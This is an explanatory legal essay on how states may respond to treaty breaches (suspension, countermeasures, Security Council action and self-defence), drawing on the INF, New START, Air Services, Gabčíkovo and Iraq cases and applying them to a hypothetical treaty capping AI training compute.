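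Russian and American officials met in Geneva on 15 January 2019. Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not fly a banned distance if the United States showed that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment. Thompson argued that an inspection could not establish how far the missile flew. Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés, but no American or NATO officials attended.

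On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal. The suspension relied on customary law and Russia's material breach, and the withdrawal relied on Article XV, with Russia's violation as the extraordinary event. Anderson (2018) had expected this combination in *What's Happening with the INF Treaty?* Taking both steps came close to an immediate exit, because withdrawal alone would have required the United States to keep complying for six months, and suspension alone would have ended as soon as Russia complied.

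Anderson also explains why the United States might not simply have terminated the treaty for breach. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States regarded twelve former Soviet republics as successors to the treaty. Four of them, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine, actively helped carry it out, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. If these countries were all parties, termination required every one except Russia to agree, including Belarus, a close Russian ally. Suspension under Article 60(2)(c) and withdrawal under Article XV did not require any other country's agreement.

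Russia could still have saved the treaty by complying. The Moscow Times (2019) noted that Washington could revoke its notice within the six months, which Article 68 also allows. But it is doubtful how much the Trump administration wanted to stay in the treaty. In a statement on the withdrawal, the White House pointed out that China and Iran each had more than 1,000 missiles of the banned ranges. Those missiles violated no treaty and would not have justified a suspension. Anderson argued that the Russian violation was "as much a vehicle" for the administration's wider aims as a motive for withdrawing.

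The withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019. From then on, the United States had no INF obligations to suspend, although under Article 70 ending a treaty does not cancel rights that have already arisen. The United States flight-tested its first missile of the banned kind on 18 August, so the suspension had mainly given it an earlier start on production.

### Russia's denial and its own suspension

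After the United States published the missile's name, Russia admitted that the 9M729 existed but insisted that its range was legal. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres. That flight could not prove that its range was legal, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel, and a missile can land sooner. The public could not check the American claim either, because Washington had released its conclusions but not the test data.

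Moscow also accused the United States of violations. It said that the launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles, that the United States used banned missiles as targets in missile defence tests, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. Washington rejected all three charges.

Putin suspended Russia's participation on 2 February, the same day as the United States. In June the Russian parliament passed a law on the suspension, which an official described as a response to a "gross violation" by the United States. Opinio Juris' *Some Remarks on the US Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2020) concludes that Article 60 was therefore Russia's legal ground too.

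The two suspensions are hard to reconcile. If the American one was lawful, it also released Russia from its obligations towards the United States, so Russia had no obligations between them to suspend. Russia could then deploy more of the missiles without wronging the United States, though the ban would still have bound it towards any other parties. Article 72 of the Vienna Convention limits this a little, because states must not obstruct a suspended treaty's return to operation. If Russia had not violated the treaty, the American suspension was a breach, and Russia had a good case for suspending the treaty in response.

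Russia also said in advance that the American suspension would be illegal. Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *INF Treaty is suspended as Moscow and Washington shift blame* raised the possibility that the treaty remained binding until the six-month notice period ended. That argument fails if Russia's breach was material, because a withdrawal clause that does not mention breach, such as Article XV, does not normally displace Article 60.

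The legality of both suspensions therefore depends on whether the 9M729 could fly more than 500 kilometres. Aljahni (2020) concludes that nobody can determine the legality of either without evidence, and suggests arbitration, mediation or a court. Neither government sought a ruling. NATO's agreement with the American finding is some evidence for it, since European allies wanted to keep the treaty and had reasons to doubt the accusation, but they were not neutral judges.

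Russia could have lawfully withdrawn years earlier under the same clause. In 2007 it tried, with American support, to persuade other countries to join the treaty or give up the same missiles. Anderson and Nelson (2019) write in *The INF Treaty* that Russia decided to cheat when this failed, though Coats's dates suggest that work on the missile may have started earlier. Withdrawal would have freed the United States to build such missiles six months later. Russia instead stayed in, denied the violation, and developed and deployed the 9M729 while the United States kept to the ban. The United States continued to comply for more than four years after it found Russia in violation.

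## Taking proportionate countermeasures

Suspension and withdrawal both weaken the treaty that State B wants State A to obey. If State B prefers to keep the compute cap in force, or doubts that the hidden data centre is a material breach, it can take countermeasures instead. Countermeasures require an earlier breach, but not a material one, so they are the main lawful response to lesser violations such as a missing declaration or a delayed inspection.

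The casebook notes to *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978) conclude that a countermeasure does not require a material breach, because the arbitrators approved an American countermeasure against France without asking whether France's breach was material. The notes are less certain that countermeasures are available after a material breach, since the more specific law of treaties might then replace the general law of countermeasures. But the International Law Commission wrote in 1966 that the right to suspend or end a treaty "arises independently of any right of reprisal", using the older word for a countermeasure. State B can therefore probably choose between taking countermeasures and suspending or ending the treaty.

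### Retorsion, countermeasures and suspension

State B can ban chip sales to State A as retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, if it never promised to allow them. But if a trade agreement between them guarantees State A 20,000 H100-equivalents a year, the same ban would break the agreement, and State B would have to justify it as a countermeasure. Governments call both kinds of ban "sanctions", so a measure called a sanction may or may not need a legal justification.

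The table compares both with suspension under Article 60.

| | Retorsion | Countermeasure | Suspension for material breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What State B needs | No breach | A breach by State A | A material breach by State A |
| What State B may withhold | Only what it does not owe | Almost anything it owes State A, under any agreement | Only duties under the treaty State A breached |
| What happens to State B's duty | State B had none | It continues, but State B is excused | It pauses |
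| Must the response be proportionate? | No | Yes | Lawyers disagree |

Countermeasures are also more flexible because State B does not have to answer in kind. The commission explained in *Countermeasures* that a state may have already performed its side of the bargain and have nothing matching to withhold, and that some duties, such as the duty not to mistreat prisoners, must never be breached in return. But it thought a response in the same or a closely related field was more likely to be proportionate.

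### What a countermeasure may aim at

Article 49 of the 2001 articles allows countermeasures only to induce the responsible state to comply. State B may use them to press State A to declare the data centre, admit inspectors and repair any harm, but not to punish State A for having hidden the building.

Mexico failed the proportionality test in a dispute with American sweetener producers. It argued that its tax on certain soft drinks was a response to American violations of the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal found that Mexico had not enacted the tax to induce the United States to comply. According to the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, a collection of later rulings on the article, the tribunal also held the tax disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued the same aim without impairing the protection it owed to foreign investors.

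State B should also choose a measure it can undo. Delayed chips can arrive later, but State B could not easily restore a factory it had destroyed. The commission recognised that some effects cannot be undone, and gave the example of a duty to notify another state of an activity, since a notice is worthless once the activity is over. Article 49 therefore requires reversibility only "as far as possible".

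The measure must target State A alone. During the First World War, Germany answered a British breach partly by sinking a Portuguese ship, the *Cysne*, and arbitrators held that reprisals were admissible only against the state that had provoked them. An oversized training run by State B would also wrong the other ten parties, so State B is safer withholding something it owes to State A alone, such as the chips. Companies elsewhere may lose business, but they have grounds for complaint only if State B has violated their own legal rights.

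### Duties that State B must keep

Article 50 prohibits countermeasures that use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights, involve reprisals that humanitarian law forbids, or break any other rule from which states can never depart. In 2007 a tribunal ruled on a case in which Suriname's patrol boats had ordered an oil rig out of waters that Guyana also claimed. It found that the order was a threat of force and rejected Suriname's argument that it was a countermeasure. State B could withhold AI chips from State A, but it could not block medicines that State A's hospitals depend on.

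State B must also keep open the channels for settling its dispute with State A. If the two states have agreed to arbitrate such disputes, State B may not refuse arbitration as a countermeasure. It may not search State A's embassy for documents about the data centre or arrest its diplomats. It may expel the diplomats, because diplomatic law already allows that.

A treaty can rule out countermeasures altogether. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) need its authorisation before they suspend trade obligations in response to a violation of its rules. State B's chip ban could therefore violate WTO law even if it met every condition in the 2001 articles. The drafters of a compute treaty could impose a similar restriction, but they would need to provide another remedy. Otherwise, a party with evidence of a lesser violation might be limited to retorsion.

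### Demanding, notifying and stopping

Under Article 52, State B must first call on State A to comply. It must then notify State A that it has decided to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate. State B can do all this almost at once because the article sets no waiting period, whereas suspending a treaty requires three months' notice.

State B may skip the notification and the offer if it needs urgent measures to preserve its rights. The commission had in mind a state that withdraws its money from the injured state's banks as soon as it receives a warning. State B could temporarily freeze State A's accounts first and explain afterwards. This exception does not clearly cover a chip embargo, but State B could argue that it does if State A is about to collect a large shipment.

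State B must suspend its countermeasures if State A has stopped the violation and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides. Filing a case does not protect State A if it continues the violation or refuses to cooperate with the proceedings. The tribunal must already exist, so a clause promising future arbitration is not enough by itself.

Under Article 53, State B must end its countermeasures once State A has both stopped the breach and repaired the harm. State A might declare the data centre in June but refuse until December to let inspectors examine whatever its chips had trained. State B could argue that this examination was part of the repair and keep withholding some chips until then.

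### How much is proportionate

Under Article 51, State B's response must be "commensurate" with its injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. The response need not be of the same kind as the breach, so State B may answer a missing declaration with a trade measure.

An older test was looser than "commensurate". In 1914, after German officers died in a misunderstanding at Naulilaa, a Portuguese post in Angola, German troops attacked several posts in the colony. Arbitrators wrote in 1928 that reprisals "out of all proportion" to the original act were unlawful, a test that still allows responses that are excessive but not extremely so. The commission chose the positive word "commensurate" because it feared that a negative test would allow too much latitude.

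In the chip example, State B could hold back 4,000 of the 20,000 chips, as many as State A had hidden, which looks proportionate, at least in quantity. Holding back all 20,000 would deprive State A of five times the capacity it had concealed. State B would have to justify the difference by the gravity of the concealment or the importance of the inspection rules. Two cases show how large a difference such an argument might justify.

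### Pan Am's smaller plane

Under a 1946 air agreement and a later exchange of notes, American airlines could fly from the US west coast to Paris via London. According to the award, published in the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) told the French authorities in February 1978 that it would resume the route with six flights a week, and that passengers would change in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller Boeing 727. France refused because the agreement regulated such changes on French and American territory but did not mention them elsewhere, which France took to mean that they were prohibited.

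Pan Am flew anyway. On 3 May French police surrounded its plane at Orly airport and sent it back to London with the passengers still on board. The United States proposed arbitration the next day. On 31 May the US aviation regulator ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles via Montreal, starting on 12 July, for as long as France barred Pan Am. The two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, so the ban never took effect. Pan Am was allowed a limited number of flights in the meantime.

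In December the arbitrators decided two to one that Pan Am could change planes in London, provided the service was continuous. They agreed unanimously that the United States had been entitled to order its ban. The second answer was only advisory under the arbitration agreement, but later courts and the commission have relied on it heavily.

The arbitrators weighed the principle at stake as well as the money that Pan Am and the French airlines stood to lose. The United States had similar agreements with many countries, and a French victory might have encouraged others to impose the same restriction. The arbitrators therefore found that the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate". The commission later described the ban as rather more severe for the French airlines than France's refusal had been for Pan Am.

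The arbitrators admitted that neither side had given them enough evidence to settle the matter and that their judgment was "very approximative". One of them, Paul Reuter, still had serious doubts about whether the American response was proportionate. He thought the arbitrators should have weighed the questions of principle by their probable effects.

State B can use this reasoning to justify withholding more than 4,000 chips. If State A can hide a data centre with few consequences, other parties may conclude that the duty to declare means little, and State B's injury then extends beyond that one data centre. But State B should support this claim with evidence, because the commission's 2001 test is stricter than "clearly disproportionate". It should also offer arbitration, as the United States did. The arbitrators warned that countermeasures carry a great risk of escalation and should be "a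 wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party".

### The diversion of the Danube

Czechoslovakia lost a case that looked stronger, although Hungary had clearly broken its promises. In 1977 the two countries agreed to build dams and power stations on the Danube and run them jointly. Czechoslovakia would build the larger power station, at Gabčíkovo, and Hungary another at Nagymaros. In 1989, when Gabčíkovo was almost finished, Hungary stopped work after fierce criticism at home.

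Czechoslovakia repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work. When talks failed, it began its own version of the project in November 1991, called Variant C, which moved the damming point about ten kilometres upstream, onto Czechoslovak territory. In October 1992 Czechoslovakia dammed the Danube and diverted between 80 and 90 per cent of its water through a canal to Gabčíkovo, returning it to the main riverbed downstream.

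In the *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was not a lawful countermeasure because it was disproportionate. Czechoslovakia had met three other conditions: Hungary had acted unlawfully, the diversion was directed against Hungary, and Czechoslovakia had asked Hungary to comply. But Czechoslovakia had taken control of the river by itself, although every country along a shared river has a right to an equitable and reasonable share of its water. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether the diversion was reversible.

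In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, the International Court of Justice judged Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube by the kind of right Hungary had lost, not by comparing the diversion with Hungary's breach in monetary terms. Hungary had agreed in 1977 to a diversion, but only as part of a project that both countries would run and benefit from. Hungary did not give up its share of the river by breaking that agreement.

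The reasoning is brief and makes the case look easier than it was. Czechoslovakia had invested heavily in works that were nearly useless without water, and the judges accepted that leaving them idle would have caused large losses and possibly environmental damage. Vereshchetin (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Vereshchetin*, thought that Czechoslovakia was "fully entitled" to the diversion as a countermeasure while Hungary persisted in its breach. The judges voted ten to five against the diversion, according to The Slovak Spectator (1997), but accepted by nine votes to six that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to start building Variant C in 1991.

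That distinction between building and operating made Hungary's own response premature. Hungary gave notice on 19 May 1992 that it was ending the 1977 treaty, with effect six days later. It relied partly on Variant C, but the court held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water that October, so in May Hungary had no breach to invoke. Hungary had also damaged its position by breaking the treaty first. It argued that an environmental emergency justified ending the treaty, but a state of necessity can only excuse a failure to perform while the emergency lasts.

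Both rulings limit how State B can respond. If State A is building a data centre that could train a system above the treaty's compute ceiling, State B has no breach to respond to until a training run crosses the ceiling, unless the treaty also bans the construction, as the ABM Treaty banned building the Krasnoyarsk radar. If State B hosted the treaty's shared register of chips, it could perhaps withhold some data from State A, but taking over the register for its own use would be disproportionate, as Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was.

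### New START

The United States applied these rules in 2023 to New START, its treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. The two sides checked compliance through inspections, data exchanges and regular notifications. They stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from returning, and complained that its own inspectors did not have equal access to the United States.

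Russia then called off a November meeting of the treaty's consultative commission in Egypt, one day before it was due to begin. The treaty's protocol required a meeting within 45 days of the requested date, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The United States found Russia in noncompliance on both counts and told Congress that it could not certify Russian compliance, but it did not claim that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit.

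On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He said Washington was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" in Ukraine and meddling with Russian nuclear facilities, The Washington Times (2023) reported. A Russian law completed the suspension a week later. The foreign ministry also accused the United States of a material breach, mainly because it had stopped counting some submarine launchers and bombers whose conversion Russia said it could not verify. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and launchers.

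### Was the Russian suspension valid?

The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid. Lawfare quotes Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who helped negotiate the treaty, as saying that it "has no provision for suspension". Even without such a provision, a state can rely on grounds in the general law of treaties, and Russia invoked two of them, material breach and a fundamental change of circumstances.

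The second ground, a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, is very narrow. The change must affect circumstances that were an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transform the duties they still have to perform. American support for Ukraine made Russia less willing to admit inspectors, but an inspection in 2023 would have involved much the same work as one in 2019. A state also cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach of a duty owed to the other party. Russia's invasion of Ukraine violated the ban on the use of force, a duty Russia owes to all states, including the United States.

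The charge of material breach was more serious, because the limits on launchers and bombers were essential provisions. If the United States had exceeded them, Russia would have had a ground to suspend. But the two sides had argued about the conversions for years in the consultative commission, and Russia's difficulty in verifying them did not prove that the weapons could still carry nuclear warheads. Russia had also refused to attend the meeting where it could have pursued the complaint. Only a week passed between Putin's speech and the law, far less than the three months' notice that the Vienna Convention normally requires.

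### What Washington withheld

New START required the United States and Russia to update each other on their forces twice a year. Russia did not provide its update in March 2023, and the United States then withheld its own. On 1 June the State Department announced four countermeasures, one of which was withholding the update. The United States also stopped notifying Russia of changes in the status or location of US missiles and launchers, according to Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia’s violation of New START* (2023). It revoked Russian inspectors' visas, refused new ones and cancelled standing clearances for Russian inspection aircraft. It also stopped sharing telemetry, the technical data that missiles transmit during test flights.

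Refusing a visa is normally retorsion, because states rarely have a duty to admit foreigners. But New START required each side to admit the other's inspectors, so refusing them visas was a countermeasure.

The measures seem to satisfy the 2001 articles. The State Department's fact sheet, *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), describes them as proportionate and reversible, and says the United States told Russia about them in advance and offered to reverse them if it complied. The measures closely matched what Russia was withholding. The only clearly irreversible effect was one the commission had foreseen, since Russia would gain nothing from learning in 2024 that a missile had moved in 2023.

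The United States also said it would continue to abide by the treaty's central limits, its most important duty. Russia had not been shown to exceed those limits, so extra American warheads would have been a response to an injury the United States had not suffered. They would also have given Russia a reason to build more of its own.

The American legal position was strong whether or not Russia's suspension was valid. A lawful suspension releases both sides, as in the INF dispute, so the United States would no longer have owed Russia the data. If the suspension was invalid, Russia was breaking the treaty and the United States could respond. The United States would have been in a weaker position if it had breached the treaty first. Russia could then have defended its own refusals as countermeasures, and a state may not take countermeasures against lawful countermeasures. But Russia's countermeasures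 would have had to aim only at American compliance, and Putin's conditions went further. They included taking account of the British and French nuclear arsenals, which New START did not cover.

The countermeasures did not bring Russia back into compliance, which is their purpose under Article 49. Moscow had linked its suspension to the war in Ukraine, and losing American data mattered little by comparison. The countermeasures did prevent Russia from receiving detailed reports on American forces while giving nothing in return, and so restored a kind of symmetry, in the language of the Air Services award.

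New START expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had used its only extension in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments had not agreed to this when the treaty ended. The United States then had no New START duties, so it could withhold its data without claiming a countermeasure. No court ruled on Russia's suspension or the American response.

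### When states that were not injured join in

Whether other states may take countermeasures to help State B depends first on whether State A's breach injured them too. Under Article 42 of the 2001 articles, the breach of a duty owed to a group injures every member if it radically changes the position of them all. Breach of a compute cap probably meets this test, as it does the similar one in Article 60(2)(c) of the Vienna Convention, so all eleven other parties could take countermeasures in their own right.

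If State B and the other ten each withheld 4,000 chips, State A would lose 44,000 for having hidden 4,000, even though each measure might look proportionate by itself. Article 51 contains no explicit rule for combining such measures, so the parties would be wise to agree on a total and divide it among themselves.

The legal dispute is whether a state that the breach did not injure may take countermeasures. Article 48 lets such a state demand that the breaching state stop if the duty protects the collective interest of a group to which both belong, or is owed to the international community as a whole, like the ban on genocide. Governments could not agree on countermeasures, so Article 54 preserves the uninjured state's right to take "lawful measures" without deciding whether these include countermeasures.

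The International Law Commission found in 2001 that practice was sparse and that states had no clearly recognised right to take countermeasures in the collective interest. Its examples were mixed. In 1978 the United States banned trade with Uganda over genocide there. In 1981, after Poland imposed martial law, Western governments suspended Polish and Soviet airlines' landing rights without giving the notice their air agreements required. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain asked for help, and European Community members, Australia, Canada and New Zealand restricted trade with Argentina.

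Governments often avoided justifying such measures as countermeasures. When the Netherlands stopped paying aid it owed Suriname in 1982, after the country's military government attacked its opponents, it cited a fundamental change of circumstances. In 1998 Britain banned Yugoslav flights without the 12 months' notice it owed, and argued that Slobodan Milošević had forfeited the notice "on moral and political grounds". Such cases show that governments will act, but they are weak evidence that the governments thought the law of countermeasures allowed it.

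The largest recent example is the freezing of roughly $300 billion in Russian central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Most of the money was in Europe, and the states that froze it were not themselves under attack. Supporters see the freeze as a lawful countermeasure to make Russia stop the war and pay for the damage. Critics answer that international law protects central bank assets from seizure, and that only Ukraine could take countermeasures. A freeze is at least reversible, but spending the reserves would be much harder to defend under Article 49, which helps explain why European governments argued for so long about whether to use the money.

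States have also disagreed about collective countermeasures against cyberattacks. In 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, said that states not directly injured by a cyber operation could take countermeasures to support the victim. France ruled out collective countermeasures the same year. Estonia has more to gain from allowing them, since a small country's own countermeasures may not sway a large attacker.

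The same inequality worries opponents. In the commission's debates, many members from developing countries feared that powerful states would use countermeasures to press weaker ones that could not realistically respond in kind. Letting uninjured states take countermeasures could make this worse, because a powerful government would no longer need to be injured itself before acting. Supporters reply that some of the gravest breaches, such as a government's persecution of its own people, may injure no other state individually, so without countermeasures by uninjured states the wrongdoer might face only protests and retorsion.

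A state outside the compute treaty would have a weak claim under either view, because State A owes the cap to the other parties and no general rule of international law yet limits how much computation a state may use to train an AI system. An outsider that wanted to help State B could refuse to sell State A any chips it had not promised to supply.

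## Security Council action and the use of force

If State A ignores the chip embargo and keeps its data centre running, its breach, however grave, does not give State B the right to destroy the building with missiles or wreck its cooling system with a cyberattack. Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations (1945) requires member states to refrain from the threat or use of force against any state's territory or political independence. The two main exceptions are that the Security Council may authorise force under Article 42 and that a state may defend itself against an armed attack under Article 51.

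A finding of material breach does not create another exception to the Charter's ban on force. If State B suspends the compute treaty, it frees itself only from its promises in that treaty. Its duty not to attack State A comes from the Charter, so that duty remains. Countermeasures may not involve force either.

### Asking the Security Council

State B can take its evidence to the Security Council. Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions, and if it considers sanctions inadequate it can authorise military action. Each step needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). If State A is one of the five, or has a close ally among them, the Council will probably not act.

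The Council does not need a treaty violation to act. In 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea for testing a nuclear weapon, although North Korea had announced three years earlier that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could also decide that a lawful training run threatened the peace, or that a flagrant breach of the compute cap did not.

### Iraq and resolution 1441

The Council's dealings with Iraq are the main reason people associate "material breach" with war. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council passed resolution 678, which authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" to expel Iraq and restore peace and security in the area. They drove Iraq out early the next year. Resolution 687 then set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres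 and its material for nuclear weapons, and let inspectors verify that it had done so.

Iraq soon began hiding equipment. In June 1991 its soldiers fired into the air to keep inspectors away from lorries carrying machinery for enriching uranium. That August, in resolution 707, the Council condemned Iraq for a material breach of the ceasefire terms. American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraq in January 1993, after the Council's president had warned of another material breach. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox, although the Council had condemned Iraq that autumn without using the words "material breach". Inspectors did not return for almost four years.

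On 8 November 2002 the Council unanimously passed resolution 1441. In its first two paragraphs, the Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" and gave it a final opportunity to comply (UN Security Council 2002, *S/RES/1441 (2002)*). Kirgis (2002), in *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*, explains that false statements by Iraq and a failure to cooperate fully would be "a further material breach", which the Council would meet at once to consider. The Council also recalled that it had warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

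American and British lawyers argued that these resolutions permitted war. They said the Council had never repealed the authority to use force in resolution 678. The ceasefire had only suspended it, on condition that Iraq disarmed, so a material breach could revive it. In their view, if Iraq did not take its final opportunity, the Council had to discuss the matter, but other states did not have to wait for it to vote. Head of Legal, a British legal blog, defends this reading because resolution 1441 requires further consideration by the Council, not a further decision.

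Opponents replied that the ceasefire belonged to the Council, so only the Council could end it. Iraqi troops had left Kuwait nearly 12 years earlier. After the vote, Mexico's ambassador insisted on the Council's "prior, explicit authorization" for any use of force, and Ireland's called the text "a resolution about disarmament, not war", UN News (2002) reported. Kirgis found some support for the opponents' view in the drafting. The United States had proposed that the Council would meet to "restore" peace and security, the verb in resolution 678, but the final text uses "secure", which could imply that the members no longer saw the situation as they had in 1990. But he pointed out that resolution 1441 does not specify what should happen if the Council met and did nothing.

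The Iraq Inquiry, an official British investigation led by Sir John Chilcot, found that diplomats had secured a unanimous vote by deliberately leaving unclear how much non-compliance would be a material breach, who would decide, and whether the Council had to pass a second resolution before anyone used force.

### The British legal advice

Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general and the British government's chief legal adviser, had to answer the question that the diplomats had avoided. In a draft of January 2003 he concluded that Britain needed a further Council decision and had no grounds for claiming self-defence, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2016). After he heard the Americans' arguments in Washington, his formal advice of 7 March was more favourable to their position. He still considered a second resolution the "safest legal course", but accepted that "a reasonable case" could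 be made for reviving resolution 678 without one, according to Irish Legal News' *Iraq Inquiry*.

According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the legal basis for military action*, he warned that a court might well disagree and that the argument would hold only if there were "strong factual grounds" for finding that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. On 13 March he decided that the "better view" was that force would be lawful. His office wrote to Downing Street the next day that strong evidence of Iraq's failure was essential to the legal case. Tony Blair's office replied that Blair had no doubt Iraq had failed.

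On 17 March Goldsmith told Parliament that authority for force came from the combined effect of resolutions 678, 687 and 1441, according to The Irish Times' *Lord Goldsmith sets out his advice on legality of action against Iraq*. His short answer did not mention his doubts of ten days earlier. The same day, Britain, Spain and the United States abandoned their draft second resolution because they could not get it through the Council. The invasion began on 20 March. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the Foreign Office's deputy legal adviser, resigned because she could not accept that the war was lawful without a second resolution. Pressure on the government to release Goldsmith's full advice increased after her resignation letter was published, according to Bindman's *Tony Blair and the Iraq war*.

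The Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, took no position on whether the war was legal, which Chilcot said only a properly constituted international court could resolve. It called the circumstances in which the government had reached its view "far from satisfactory". The Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary* notes that officials formally asked Goldsmith for advice on 9 December and told him not to answer immediately. Until 27 February, Downing Street could not have been sure that he would find a legal basis for war without another Council decision. According to The Independent's *Chilcot report*, Chilcot also said that there had been "no imminent threat" from Saddam Hussein in March 2003, and that Britain had undermined the Council's authority by acting without majority support.

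Goldsmith was right to demand strong evidence, but nobody independently tested the evidence before the war. The British government had presented its judgements about Iraq's weapons with a certainty that Chilcot found unjustified, and searches after the invasion found no stockpiles. Inspectors had found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but Iraq had begun destroying them under supervision. Even if the revival argument was legally correct, it let the governments that wanted to invade decide whether its factual condition was met.

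### Why the phrase means something else in Article 60

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows a party to stop performing a treaty on the ground of material breach. Iraq had violated binding Security Council decisions. Kirgis thinks the Council was treating its resolutions as enough like treaties for Article 60 to apply. Alternatively, a state that violates such a resolution also violates the UN Charter, which is a treaty.

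Article 60 does not explain how a breach could lead to war. It could at most have released other states from the ceasefire. The Charter's ban on force would still have bound them, so their lawyers needed resolution 678 to justify using force. The Council also decided for itself that Iraq was in breach, which Article 60 leaves to the parties, and defined a further breach without asking whether Iraq had violated an essential provision.

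A compute treaty would have no earlier Security Council authorisation of force comparable to resolution 678, so even if State B proved that State A's hidden data centre was a material breach, the breach would not revive any authority to use force.

### Armed attack and imminence

Without Council authorisation, State B would have to claim self-defence to justify using force. Article 51 preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures, and requires the defending state to report to the Council immediately. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, and that supplying weapons to rebels does not count as one. The response must also be necessary, meaning that peaceful measures would not work, and proportionate, which most lawyers judge by what it takes to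 stop the attack.

Training an AI system is not an armed attack, even if a treaty prohibits it. If State A used the finished system for a cyberattack that blew up power stations, many governments would probably call that an armed attack.

The harder question is whether State B may strike first. In 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many lawyers use this as the test for self-defence against an attack that has not yet begun.

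Some governments read "occurs" in Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and reject any right to use force in self-defence before an attack happens. They do so partly because outsiders can check whether an attack has happened much more easily than whether one was imminent. Others accept a right to act against an imminent attack but nothing earlier. Goldsmith took this position in his 2003 advice, which the Guardian later printed as *Full text* (Goldsmith, 2005), and a panel of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general agreed in 2004. The panel thought a state facing a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council.

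President George W. Bush's administration went further in its 2002 security strategy, claiming a right to act against grave threats even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. It argued that terrorists and secret weapons programmes may give no visible warning, so a government that waits until an attack is imminent could lose a city. The objection is that any state could use this reasoning to justify attacking a rival it feared, and the rival could do the same. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

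In 2017 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, described a more flexible idea of imminence, whose factors include the likely scale of an attack and whether there would be another chance to stop it. Those who think that superintelligence could kill everyone have reason to prefer it, since a successful training run might leave no other chance. But this version only affects how early a state may act against an attack, and somebody must still be planning one. A government that trains a dangerous system believing it is safe may be reckless, but it is not preparing to attack State B.

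### Protective Actions in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would nevertheless treat the development of superintelligence as a matter of self-defence. Its Article XII cites Article 51 of the Charter and states that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. A party could take "Protective Actions" if there were credible evidence that any state or other actor was developing superintelligence in violation of the draft's main limits, or imminently intended to do so. These actions could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

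Under the draft, Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", a party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government, and must limit civilian harm "wherever practical". It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, though it can delay this for security reasons. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, the chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or the party itself concludes that the threat has passed.

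Scher and colleagues explain that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. They make theirs explicit because they think deterrence depends on clarity and written conditions may prevent misuse. They also want parties to wait for a ruling where possible, so an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher called the destruction of AI infrastructure a last resort and offered the precedents only as evidence that countries sometimes do such things.

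The draft presumes that unauthorised training beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, which makes the evidence requirement weaker than it looks. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval. Sixteen H100s, which cost about \$500,000 in 2025, would exceed that threshold in about 15 days at 50% utilisation. A laboratory that did this without approval could arguably fall under the presumption. Bombing it would surely be disproportionate, but proportionality would be the main legal obstacle left, and the attacking state would be the first to judge whether its attack was proportionate.

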